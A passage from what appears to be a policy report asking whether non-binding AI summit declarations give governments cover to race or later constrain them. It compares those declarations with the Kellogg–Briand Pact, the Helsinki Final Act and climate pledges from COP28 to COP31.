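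A declaration could also make a government that is already racing race harder. Suppose the government is considering an extra measure, such as a subsidy for a national developer, with a gain of 2.5. It would reject the measure if the penalty for looking reckless were 3, but adopt it if a declaration lowered the penalty to 2. For the declaration to work as cover in this case, the government must have been close to rejecting the measure, but it need not have been close to staying out of the race altogether. In both cases the evidence should include some hesitation before the signing, such as a plan that ministers delayed, reduced or dropped because they feared looking reckless.

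### How close were five governments to holding back?

**The United States** was not close to needing a declaration as cover for racing. Officials had linked the chip controls of October 2022 to keeping a large lead, a year before the first summit declaration. President Biden worried about the dangers of AI, but his administration treated safety and leadership as compatible and made leading the world in trustworthy AI a national aim. Under President Trump, racing may even help the government politically, because his supporters like to hear that America is winning. If so, there is no political damage for a declaration to reduce.

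**China** had aimed to lead the world in AI since 2017. Its government has less to fear from voters than the other governments do, so any cover would have to work abroad. The human rights research suggests that a shield should reduce pressure from other states. American pressure on China did not fall, and Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024, a year after both countries had endorsed the Bletchley text. Beijing may have gained more goodwill among developing countries, but they were not trying to slow China down.

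France adopted a national AI strategy in 2018, and Macron publicly justified investment by arguing that Europe had fallen behind. An audience that shares this fear will criticise a president for moving too slowly. The record lacks the signs of French hesitation we would expect if the model applied, and the summit's chief organiser had reportedly dismissed catastrophic risk as science fiction.

**India** had even less reason to apologise for competing, and in Alanoca and Okolo's account it advertised its ambitions more than it hid them. They describe a summit built around "middle powers" and "AI sovereignty", in which countries outside the two superpowers would find their own way. A government that presents catching up as independence from foreign companies improves its reputation by racing. They also thought the summit continued the shift they had seen in Paris, from governance and safety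 towards innovation and national champions.

**The United Kingdom** is the best candidate for a government that used a declaration as cover, because it had a public reputation for caution and did change direction. Rishi Sunak's turning of the "sovereign capabilities" taskforce towards safety in 2023 makes it the clearest case among the five of a government that could have gone either way. But that shift, around the first summit, was away from racing (see the last row of the table). The move back came later, under Labour, which had its own reasons to promise growth. Labour published its plan to seize the opportunities of AI on 13 January 2025 and refused to sign the Paris declaration four weeks later. A government looking for cover would have been unlikely to refuse.

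Cabinet papers might one day show that a minister in London or Paris privately hesitated for fear of the headlines, until a summit made them easier to bear. But the public record gives more support to the second row of the table, in which governments had already decided to race and signing a declaration made little difference.

### Pointing to a summit in reply to critics

The most direct evidence that declarations worked as cover would be a government citing a summit to defend a race policy. For example, a critic might ask a minister why the country was hurrying to build systems that might be catastrophic, and the minister would answer that the country had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

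Macron's speech to investors in Paris is the closest fit, because he left regulation for his meeting with heads of state the next day. It shows how a leader can keep speed and regulation apart by giving each audience a different message, as Brunsson described. But investors were unlikely to object to speed, so the speech doesn't show whether he won over anyone who was worried.

In his foreword to the action plan, Peter Kyle appealed to Britain's record on safety, but this is a weaker example because he was not replying to a critic.

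Even if a minister cited a declaration in direct reply to a critic, that would not show it worked as cover, since ministers cite whatever helps them. The critic would also have to be satisfied, and campaigners plainly were not. The Future of Life Institute urged governments not to sign in Paris, and ControlAI attacked the draft for ignoring superintelligence. Each weak declaration gave these groups a new grievance, whereas effective cover would have reduced their criticism.

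People who pay less attention may be easier to reassure. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam concedes that the Bletchley text was non-binding and short on detail, but still credits it with showing that the major powers saw AI as more than a commercial race. The signatories therefore earned some goodwill from him with a text that required very little. But he is a business academic writing an opinion piece, and he goes on to attack the later summits as trade fairs for technology companies. He complains that industry has captured the meetings, not that governments use them to excuse a race.

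Opinion surveys could test this better than officials' statements. If people who heard about a declaration became less worried about their government's AI policy, and politicians knew it, the declaration could have worked as cover. If they became more worried, because 28 countries had signed a statement that AI might cause catastrophic harm, the declaration would have made it harder for governments to race.

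### Governments that boast about racing

Several leaders have praised the race in public. The White House titled its action plan "Winning the Race", Macron told investors that France was back in it, and Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could lead it in some industries. Politicians don't usually boast about things they expect to be ashamed of, so this is a serious objection to the cover account, which assumes that racing harms a government's reputation.

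One reply is that the leading competitors depend on other governments that may still be embarrassed to support the race. American companies need foreign investors, customers and data centre sites. A government that supplies these may have voters who dislike the race, or who dislike depending on one of the competitors. It can cite a declaration about trust and wider access to present the arrangement as cooperation. The declaration would then give cover to the ally or host and benefit the leading competitor, which needs no cover itself.

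Alanoca and Okolo partly support this. They argue that when a government builds critical infrastructure on a private company's closed systems, which it cannot audit, sovereignty becomes "a marketing opportunity". They also think the language of "democratic AI" in New Delhi made the summit look like an alternative model, even though industry set much of its tone. A host could use such language to make dependence on a foreign developer look like self-determination. But they do not identify a government that accepted a data centre or bought a system because a declaration had made it respectable. Local opposition to data centres is also usually about electricity, water and land, which a sentence about trustworthy AI does little to address.

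The threshold model gives a rough sense of how much this kind of cover could matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading government gains 10 from racing, 3 of which depends on its partners, and loses 2. If every partner withdrew, its gain would fall to 7, which is still more than it loses, so it would still race. It might race more slowly, with fewer chips sold and fewer places to build, so the partners' embarrassment is useful to people who want limits. But cover among allies would decide whether the leader races at all only if the leader depended on them for almost everything it hoped to gain.

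## Have unenforceable declarations later constrained the states that signed them?

Two famous texts suggest that an unenforceable promise may still restrain governments later. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war without creating any way to stop one. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies promised to respect human rights in a document that was not a treaty. Many people at the time thought both texts were empty, but both later helped people who wanted to hold governments to their promises. Historians disagree about how much of what followed was due to the texts. That matters for the channel account, which depends on weak AI declarations gaining force in a similar way.

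### From the Kellogg–Briand Pact to Nuremberg

In the first article of the pact, formally the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), the parties condemned "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies" and renounced it as an instrument of national policy. In the second, they agreed to settle their disputes only by peaceful means. Fifteen governments, including those of Germany, Italy and Japan, signed in Paris on 27 August 1928, and dozens more joined later. The pact was a binding treaty, so it shows what can happen when a promise lacks enforcement, but not when it also lacks legal force, as the AI declarations do.

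The signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact went on arming. The US Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929, and within a month Congress had authorised 15 new cruisers. Governments had stated in letters before the signing that they kept the right of self-defence, which the pact did not define.

Japan exploited that gap. Its army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931, but its government called the operation self-defence and never declared war. In January 1932 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of state, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation created by breaking the pact. The League of Nations took the same position in March. This policy, known as the Stimson doctrine, did not make Japan leave. Japan set up a puppet state, withdrew from the League and held Manchuria until 1945. But most governments had refused to recognise Japan's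 legal title to the territory, so China kept its claim.

After the Second World War, the Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg for "crimes against peace", meaning planning and waging aggressive war. Defence lawyers objected that no law had made this a crime when their clients did it. The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact had not mentioned individuals, courts or punishment. The judges replied that states which had renounced war as an instrument of policy had thereby accepted that such a war was illegal, and that those who planned one were committing a crime. They added that courts had long punished soldiers for breaking the Hague rules on warfare, which did not mention punishment either. They convicted 12 defendants on the count of waging aggressive war. According to World History Commons, a teaching site, the pact also served as a legal basis for the Tokyo trials, and similar wording appears in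 the UN Charter. In the Charter, governments went further than in the pact by banning the threat or use of force as well as war, and by giving the Security Council power to act against offenders.

The judges could apply this reasoning only because Germany had lost. The pact gave the victors a charge they could defend in law, and without it they would probably have looked more like conquerors taking revenge. But it constrained the defeated governments only after armies had already done so. Some of the judges also came from the Soviet Union, which had itself invaded Poland and Finland.

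### Did the pact reduce conquest?

Two Yale law professors, Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, argue that the effect was larger. They summarised their case in *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, which Gulf News republished from the New York Times before their 2017 book *The Internationalists* came out. With 18 law students, they examined every known case since 1816 in which a state acquired territory during a military conflict.

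| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | About one every 10 months | About one every four years |
| Territory taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| A state's yearly risk of losing territory to conquest | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The amount of land taken per year fell by about 95 percent. States did not stop conquering immediately after 1928, but Hathaway and Shapiro found that almost all the conquests of the next 20 years were later undone. The Allies returned Manchuria to China and freed Ethiopia from Italy, reversing conquests made since 1928 rather than only those made since war broke out in 1939. The Soviet Union was the one large exception among the victors. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that nuclear weapons and trade also discouraged conquest. They argue that both explanations depend on what the pact established, because trade is a better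 route to wealth than annexation only if other states will not let a conqueror keep the land.

Nicholas Mulder, a historian, made the most damaging criticism in *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*. He showed that conquest had nearly stopped seven years before the pact. He found only two transfers of territory that involved force between March 1921 and April 1928. The United States annexed a reef in the Pacific and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic, about 1,100 square miles in total. The rate of 0.28 conquests a year was almost exactly the rate since the Second World War, and much less land was taken per year. By ending their first period in 1928, Hathaway and Shapiro averaged these quiet years with a century of empire-building.

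Mulder thinks the League of Nations has at least as good a claim as the pact to have ended conquest. He also thinks economic globalisation made the pact possible, since conquest resumed when world trade collapsed in the 1930s. The great powers signed because they already held what they wanted, and a ban on war protected it. This is the selection problem again, because a text that suits its signatories will seem to have worked. But it doesn't explain everything, since seven quiet decades are more surprising than seven quiet years after an exhausting war, and the League was gone by 1946.

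The reversals are also weaker evidence than they look. Victors usually take back what the losers have seized. There were hardly any conquests between 1921 and 1928, so returning everything taken since 1928 would have had almost the same results as returning everything taken since 1921. Japan also lost Taiwan and Korea, which it had acquired in 1895 and 1910.

Other scholars question how far conquest has declined or what the decline means. *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) used more complete data and found that attempts to take whole states became rare, but attempts to take part of a state's territory remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. A critic at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, who had not yet read the book, doubted that a count of conquests could show whether governments had changed their minds about what war is for.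 The Weaker Party's *what's the difference?* (2022) reports that the political scientist Tanisha Fazal gives some credit to a norm, but dates it to the League's Covenant and adds that the United States enforced it after 1945. If she is right, the norm needed a superpower to enforce it.

The pact's clearest effect was on the law. Governments still invoke the rule that conquest gives no legal title to territory. In October 2022, 143 of them did so in the UN General Assembly when they rejected Russia's claim to have annexed four regions of Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. It is much harder to show that the pact itself caused the fall in conquest.

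### The bargain at Helsinki

The Soviet leadership wanted the West to accept Europe's borders after the Second World War, including those of the communist states in the east. In the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), 35 governments, including the United States and Canada, agreed to regard all European frontiers as inviolable and not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. Moscow had to accept a clause saying that states could change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which West Germany wanted so that the two German states could one day unite.

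In return the Soviet bloc accepted Principle VII, on human rights. The governments promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. They also gave all ten principles equal weight, so a government could not easily claim that non-intervention overrode human rights. On humanitarian cooperation, they made more practical promises about family reunions, travel and information.

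Three provisions near the end of the document turned out to be important. The signatories declared that it could not be registered as a treaty with the United Nations, which made it easier to sign. Each signatory had to publish the text at home and make it known "as widely as possible". They also set a meeting for 1977 in Belgrade to discuss how the promises were being kept.

Few people expected much from the Helsinki accords. Pap (2025) recalls in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, a review of recent scholarship, that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said the Soviets could write the humanitarian provisions in Swahili for all the difference they would make. American conservatives attacked President Ford for legitimising Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, and dissidents there at first saw a Western surrender. These critics thought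 Helsinki was cover, in the sense this report uses for the AI summits.

### How dissidents used the text

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a few activists in Andrei Sakharov's Moscow flat and founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected cases in which Soviet officials had broken the Helsinki Final Act and reported them to the governments that had signed it. The Act's commitments gave them a standard for this work, because they could compare the treatment of a particular prisoner or the refusal of an exit visa with a particular clause.

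The Soviet records published in National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) show that the secret police, the KGB, took this seriously. Its head, Yuri Andropov, had told the leadership in December 1975 that the country held 860 political prisoners and would have to keep jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought. In November 1976 he accused the group of trying to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity about Helsinki. By January 1977, according to a memorandum listed in Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups*, the KGB was planning to stop the group and its branches in Ukraine and Lithuania. In 1978 a court sentenced Orlov to seven years in labour camps and five in exile. The few members still free dissolved the group in 1982.

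Czechoslovak dissidents used the Final Act differently. Their declaration of 1 January 1977, reproduced in RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997), relies mainly on two UN human rights covenants. These were binding treaties that had come into force in Czechoslovakia in March 1976, and the government had printed them in its own collection of laws. The declaration goes through their articles on free expression, education, religion and the right to leave the country, and describes how officials broke each one. It treats Helsinki as confirming the covenants, and the name "Charter 77" refers partly to the review of the Final Act due in Belgrade that year. Charter 77 is therefore poor evidence of what a political declaration can do without any law to support it.

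Police arrested Václav Havel and two companions on 6 January, on their way to deliver the charter to parliament, but four Western newspapers published it the next day. The documents collected by the National Security Archive (2007) record that police had interrogated 251 people by April. They also record that the party leadership decided nobody should be charged for signing alone, only on other grounds. This may be a small case of a government constrained by its own words, since prosecuting people for quoting a law it had just published would have been awkward. The decision didn't protect the signatories for long. In October 1979 a court sentenced six of them to between two and five years in prison for subversion, and the same month US State Department analysts called the movement's prospects "bleak".

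### What Belgrade and Madrid added

At the Belgrade meeting, from October 1977 to March 1978, the Soviet delegation refused any new promise on human rights, and the governments agreed on little beyond meeting again in Madrid in 1980. But diplomatic practice changed. In a chapter that Pap summarises, Andrei Zagorski explains that Western governments had previously raised individual cases in private. At Belgrade, President Carter's delegation began to name victims in front of the other delegations.

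The Madrid meeting lasted almost three years and nearly failed after Poland imposed martial law in December 1981. The governments still reached an agreement in 1983, which added language on trade unions and religious freedom and scheduled expert meetings on human rights and on contacts between people. But the process had limits. By then the Soviet authorities had broken the Moscow group, whose reports Western diplomats had been using. Private organisations never gained direct access to the negotiations, according to Zagorski, so they depended on governments to speak for them.

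The US Congress had set up a commission in 1976 to monitor compliance, and its staff in Washington regularly read the dissidents' reports. American groups used the same text at home. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, cited American promises on human rights abroad to draw attention to racial discrimination in the United States.

### The "Helsinki effect" and its sceptics

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argued that the human rights norms of the Final Act contributed directly to the end of communism in the Soviet bloc. In his view, these norms changed what East and West negotiated about and gave scattered opponents a common platform. Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, put more weight on the activists. In her account, a cross-border network made human rights in the Soviet bloc a central subject of East–West diplomacy.

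Sceptics point out that in 1985, ten years after Helsinki, the CIA concluded that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. If nothing had changed after that, the Final Act would look like a failure. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power that year, in a country whose economy had stagnated, and later declined to use force to save the governments of Eastern Europe. Blanton's *The End of the Cold War* lists internal reform, economic disparity and diplomacy among the causes that historians debate.

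Some research combines the two explanations. Douglas Selvage, whose chapter Pap also reviews, studied the files of the communist security services. He found that the services had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82 but could not eliminate the wider network, because their governments needed Western economic help and arms control agreements. Western politicians could make these depend partly on the treatment of dissidents. On this view, the Final Act gave Western politicians specific demands to make, and economic dependence gave Moscow a reason to consider them. Oliver Bange, in the same volume, describes Gorbachev's government as trading human rights concessions for military security.

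Gorbachev probably mattered more to the revolutions of 1989 than Helsinki did. Poland's Solidarity movement grew out of strikes and had the support of the Catholic Church, and East Germans would have wanted to leave whatever their government had signed. But the Final Act probably affected who was ready to take over and on what terms. Havel went from prison to the presidency in 1989. The following year a Russian court annulled Orlov's conviction, ruling that it was no crime to criticise officials for not complying with international agreements. Political change made that ruling possible, and Helsinki gave the judges a reason for it.

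### Rhetorical entrapment

Political scientists have explained more precisely how words can bind a government that never meant them. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig 2001) tries to explain why the European Union opened membership talks in 1998 with five formerly communist countries when most of its members had wanted to delay. The applicants did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the EU but accounted for no more than about 5 percent of the members' trade, so they could not threaten the members. Letting them in would also have raised the EU's budget by between 20 percent and two thirds, unless it cut its farm and regional spending.

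Schimmelfennig's explanation has four steps. A government declares its support for a standard, either sincerely or because it is convenient. Later, its interests conflict with that standard. Other members of the same community then point out in public that its conduct does not match its words. The government gives way, or at least stops objecting, without necessarily changing its mind, because open opposition would damage its credibility with people it must keep dealing with. EU leaders had said for decades that their community was open to all the democracies of Europe, so those reluctant to admit new members could not openly say that they had meant only the rich democracies.

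Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, used the same method after Ukraine applied to join the EU in 2022. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes him pressing the Netherlands to say publicly whether it saw a place for Ukraine there.

A government facing this pressure can play down the standard, reinterpret it, call it irrelevant to the case at hand or appeal to a competing one. Schimmelfennig argues that these responses are harder to use when the standard is clear and consistent. He concedes that he has no direct evidence of the governments' motives, and that the main sign of entrapment is silence from those who would otherwise object. This is weak evidence, because a government may stop objecting for other reasons, such as a private concession on farm subsidies.

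Entrapment also needs a community that its members want to belong to. Japan escaped by leaving the League. In the 1970s, the Soviet government jailed the members of the Moscow group who quoted its promises. Entrapment had much chance of working only under Gorbachev, who spoke of a "common European home" and wanted the Soviet Union to belong to it.

### When weak texts gain force

The two cases and Schimmelfennig's theory suggest four conditions under which an unenforceable declaration can constrain its signatories. The first is a promise specific enough for someone to name a breach. The second is that the signatories have to meet again and account for what they have done. The third is that some groups can invoke the promise and have allies with something to offer or withhold. The fourth is a crisis or a change of leadership that makes the old promise useful to people in power.

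Not every success had all four. The Kellogg–Briand Pact had no scheduled review, but a world war and a complete victory made up for that. Helsinki had all four, though the change of leadership came ten years later. Influential allies seem to matter most, since in both cases the text had little effect on its main violators until stronger parties took it up.

These conditions come from two of the best-known cases, which is a biased way to choose evidence. People remember Helsinki because of 1989 and forget the declarations that led to nothing. At the World Food Conference of 1974, governments proclaimed that within a decade no child would go to bed hungry. In 1971 the UN General Assembly declared the Indian Ocean a zone of peace and called on the great powers to remove their bases, but the United States then expanded its base on Diego Garcia. Some of the Final Act's own promises also failed.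 Its signatories promised steps towards "general and complete disarmament", which never came, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 despite the promise on frontiers, the part Moscow had wanted most.

The UN's target for foreign aid is a better test, because it met most of the conditions and still had little effect on most donors. In 1970 the General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7 percent of their national product in aid by the middle of the decade. The number was exact, an OECD committee published each donor's figures every year, and charities campaigned on it for half a century. Sweden, Norway and Denmark reached the target, but most donors never did, and the United States never accepted it. Britain reached it in 2013, made it a legal duty in 2015 and cut its aid to 0.5 percent in 2021. A specific promise with regular review is evidently not enough when the beneficiaries can't withhold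 anything from the government that made it. Climate pledges, which governments also review on a schedule, may be another such case.

### How the AI declarations compare

The ratings below are judgements, with Helsinki as the standard for "strong". A crisis depends on events outside the text, so the last column rates how clearly each declaration describes a danger that a crisis could remind people of.

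| Text | Specific promise | Scheduled review | Groups able to invoke it | Danger described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Weak | Weak | Fair | Strong |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | Weak | None | Fair | Weak |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | Fair | Fair | Fair | Strong |
| Paris, 2025 | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None | Weak | None |

Bletchley is the most useful of the five to a critic after an accident, because the governments that signed its warning could not easily claim that nobody had seen the danger. But the warning acknowledges a danger without promising to do anything about it. Orlov could report that officials had imprisoned someone for his beliefs, contrary to Principle VII, but nobody can report a comparable breach of a resolution to cooperate. The signatories agreed to meet again but not to examine one another's conduct.

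The Seoul ministers came closest to the Helsinki pattern when they planned work on thresholds. Campaigners in the 27 countries can still ask their governments what became of that work, but they can't ask Beijing, and the French hosts dropped the subject at the meeting that should have served as the review. The leaders' declaration has practical plans in its annex but sets no deadline for reporting on them. The promises companies made at Seoul gave critics something more definite, but those promises don't bind states.

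The follow-up events and UN plans in the Paris text are of some use to diplomats but little use to people worried about dangerous models, and critics cannot quote them against Washington or London. Critics can invoke almost nothing in the New Delhi text, because a government can ignore every initiative in it without contradicting itself. A poorer country could reasonably quote the text's passages on access when asking for affordable computing power, but that has nothing to do with limiting a race.

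Influential allies are the hardest thing for the AI summits to reproduce. Western governments could offer Moscow trade and arms control, and EU members had to face one another every month. The countries that would have to restrain themselves on AI have the most to offer and withhold. The United States and China could press each other, but few other governments could put much pressure on either. The summits also create only weak ties among participants, who meet for a few days a year with a different host each time.

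Elections weaken entrapment further. The Soviet leaders who heard their promises quoted back to them in 1977 had made those promises themselves in 1975. After the change of government in Washington, JD Vance could move away from Bletchley's concern with safety without contradicting himself. A British minister would find that harder, even after a change of party, because Labour has kept the safety institute and says it takes the risks seriously.

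The Kellogg–Briand Pact and the Helsinki Final Act were also slow to gain force. The Nuremberg indictments came 17 years after the pact, and the Berlin Wall fell 14 years after Helsinki. If human-level AI arrives within about five years of the Paris summit, as the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind expected, a declaration that gained force that slowly would do so only after the models its signatories were worried about had arrived.

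## What does the record of climate pledges beside fossil-fuel expansion show?

Governments have met at yearly UN climate conferences, known as COPs, since 1995, and many have expanded their production of coal, oil and gas over the same period. Researchers have decades of data from this period, which they don't have for the AI summits. In the Paris Agreement, a treaty adopted in 2015, governments set the goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Researchers can compare emissions and production plans with those limits.

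### Planned production and pledged cuts

Production Gap (2025) adds up the fossil fuels that governments plan or expect to produce. The total for 2030 was 120 percent above the level consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C and 77 percent above the level for 2°C. Two years earlier, the figures were 110 and 69 percent. Of 20 major producers, which account for about 80 percent of world output, 17 planned to produce more of at least one fossil fuel by 2030.

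The earlier figures came out in November 2023, a few weeks before governments at COP28 first called for a transition away from fossil fuels. The plans therefore grew after the call, as the cover account predicts. But actual output may fall short of these plans, because several exporters may be counting on the same customers. If demand is lower than they expect, some of the oil will stay in the ground. Supply from coal and oil has grown more slowly since 2015 than forecasters expected, according to RTTNews' *Global Warming Will Breach 1.5°C, Requiring Deep, Fast Cuts, UN Reports* (2026).

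The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes a similar comparison for emissions every year. Its October 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. If governments fully carry out their latest pledges, emissions will fall by 11 to 15 percent by 2035. They would need to fall by 45 percent to follow the lowest path still available, on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

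The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes. It would have been 25 billion if UNEP had kept the previous year's path, which assumed that cuts began in 2020. UNEP dropped that path because it was no longer achievable, so the smaller gap is not evidence of progress.

The gap between pledges and current policies has also narrowed for a reason unrelated to efforts to cut emissions. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that the United States left the Paris Agreement, so UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculation and used current American policies instead. Anyone who measures hypocrisy by this gap will therefore count the withdrawal of a pledge as an improvement, and would do the same if a government stopped endorsing AI declarations.

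### Two hosts that expanded production

Sultan Al Jaber presided over COP28 in Dubai while running ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. In 2022 ADNOC could pump about four million barrels a day. That November, a year after the United Arab Emirates won the right to host the summit, the company moved its deadline for reaching five million from 2030 to 2027 and approved $150 billion in spending over five years.

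ADNOC had set the five-million target in 2018, so the summit did not cause the expansion. More than 100 American and European lawmakers asked for Al Jaber's removal, and hosting the summit led journalists to look at ADNOC's plans much more closely than they would have otherwise, but the company went ahead with the expansion. In the threshold model, the government was already well past the point where criticism could change its decision.

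Brazil, which hosted COP30 in Belém in November 2025, raised its oil production from about 3 million barrels a day in 2022 to almost 3.8 million in 2025. Three weeks before the conference, Brazil's environmental agency let the state-controlled company Petrobras drill an exploratory well off the mouth of the Amazon. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva then asked the delegates for a roadmap away from fossil fuels. He had defended drilling by arguing that oil revenue would pay for the energy transition. This could be a sincere policy for a middle-income country, but every producer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will cut production.

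Neither government needed a climate text to start expanding fossil fuels. COP31's host, Turkey, mainly imports fossil fuels, but its emissions rose more in 2025 than those of any other country except the United States, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

### From Dubai to Antalya

| Conference | What the main text says about fossil fuels |
|---|---|
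| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | Calls on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | Does not name fossil fuels, but refers to the Dubai outcome as the "UAE Consensus" |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | No main text adopted; the last draft did not name fossil fuels |

The Dubai wording came with qualifications. Countries were to contribute "in a nationally determined manner", and the next paragraph recognised a role for "transitional fuels", which most readers took to mean natural gas. At Belém, more than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai call but could not get it into the decision, and Brazil offered to write one outside the formal talks.

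The dispute over fossil fuels prevented an overarching decision at COP31 in Antalya, which ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. It was the first conference since 2009 to finish without one, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). In its account, a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, while more than 130 parties refused a text that left them out. Delegates adopted 36 other decisions, by the presidency's count.

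Others blame the European Union for the collapse. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) argue that the EU threatened to walk out over the wording, although many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. In *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, Hürriyet Daily News quotes sources in the Turkish presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

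These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The final draft referred indirectly to the 2023 deal without naming fossil fuels, according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*, an AFP report. The Saudis may have accepted that wording. The figure of 130 may also count supporters of the stronger wording rather than governments that objected to the draft in the hall. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) names only the EU, the UK and "several climate-vulnerable nations" as having rejected the draft.

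In Antalya, the negotiator for Saudi Arabia, a fossil-fuel producer, resisted a particular sentence by saying that countries should choose among climate solutions "depending on their national circumstances". The negotiator, Mohammad Ayoub, was using almost the same phrase as the Bletchley signatories, and countries at an AI summit might use it the same way if anyone proposed a comparable sentence.

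The dispute is some evidence that non-binding wording matters to governments. If the Dubai sentence had no effect, Saudi Arabia had little reason to oppose repeating it, and the EU had little reason to lose a whole agreement over its absence. Both were also addressing audiences at home, so the wording may matter less than the dispute suggests.

The objectors refused a weak text, as the Future of Life Institute had urged governments to do at the Paris AI summit. They prevented a retreat from the Dubai wording, but the pact's calls for action on methane, forests and adaptation finance were also lost, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports. AI summits don't carry this risk in the same form, because a host can publish a declaration with whichever governments are willing to sign. A single country can block a decision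 at a COP, but the Paris AI statement was published even though the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

### How much did the Paris Agreement lower projected warming?

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, which is the best evidence for climate diplomacy. In December 2015 the Climate Action Tracker, a project run by research institutes, estimated that the policies then in force would lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Its November 2026 estimate was 2.7°C, as reported in Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action*. UNEP's current figure is 2.8°C. Emissions growth has also slowed, from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

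The tracker estimated in 2015 that the first national pledges, if kept, would lead to 2.7°C of warming. Governments as a group have therefore adopted policies that would lead to roughly the same warming as those pledges. Methods have changed since then, so the match is partly luck. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of a single year's improvement to changes in method. Still, the result is better than one would expect from the production figures.

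It is harder to say how much of the fall the agreement caused. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's claim that the agreement played a key role. UNEP is part of the UN system that produced the agreement, so it is not neutral, though it cites evidence that climate policies have cut emissions. The main rival explanation is cheap solar power. German subsidies and Chinese factories had brought down its price well before 2015, and solar and wind have since grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Some of the fall in projected warming therefore corrects forecasts that were too pessimistic about technology. The agreement may also have helped solar and wind grow, by giving investors a sense of where policy was likely to move.

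The timing suggests that the wording of later summits made little difference. The tracker's latest figure is the same as its estimates for 2021 to 2024, so most of the improvement had happened by 2021. The Dubai call, the most explicit that governments have agreed on fossil fuels, came in the middle of this plateau. Fossil-fuel emissions may fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but the researchers quoted in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) attribute this partly to the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and one expects a rebound.

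The Paris Agreement probably deserves some of the credit for the fall, and cheap technology more. This is only a reasonable guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, and the two causes probably reinforced each other.

### Pledges used in court

A climate pledge can protect a government from public criticism, but a claimant can also use it in court as evidence of what the government knew or accepted as necessary, and ask a judge to order the government to act.

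The Dutch foundation Urgenda brought the first such case. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, when the government expected to manage 17 percent at most. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 under the European Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty that requires states to protect life and private and family life. The convention doesn't mention emissions, so the judges took the 25 percent from a 2007 scientific report, which gave a range of 25 to 40 percent for developed countries and which successive climate conferences had cited. They also noted that the Netherlands had aimed for 30 percent until 2011 and had not explained why less was now enough.

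Non-binding texts thus helped to define a binding duty. The Dutch government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam early to comply with it, and emissions in 2020 were about 25 percent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic and a mild winter.

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied similar reasoning to all states. The General Assembly had asked for its opinion after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges unanimously found that states have legal duties to protect the climate under both treaties and customary law. They treated 1.5°C as the main agreed limit because governments had described it that way in later conference decisions, although the Paris Agreement itself gives more weight to "well below 2°C". They also said that a state which fails to take appropriate action, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels,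 may be committing a wrongful act.

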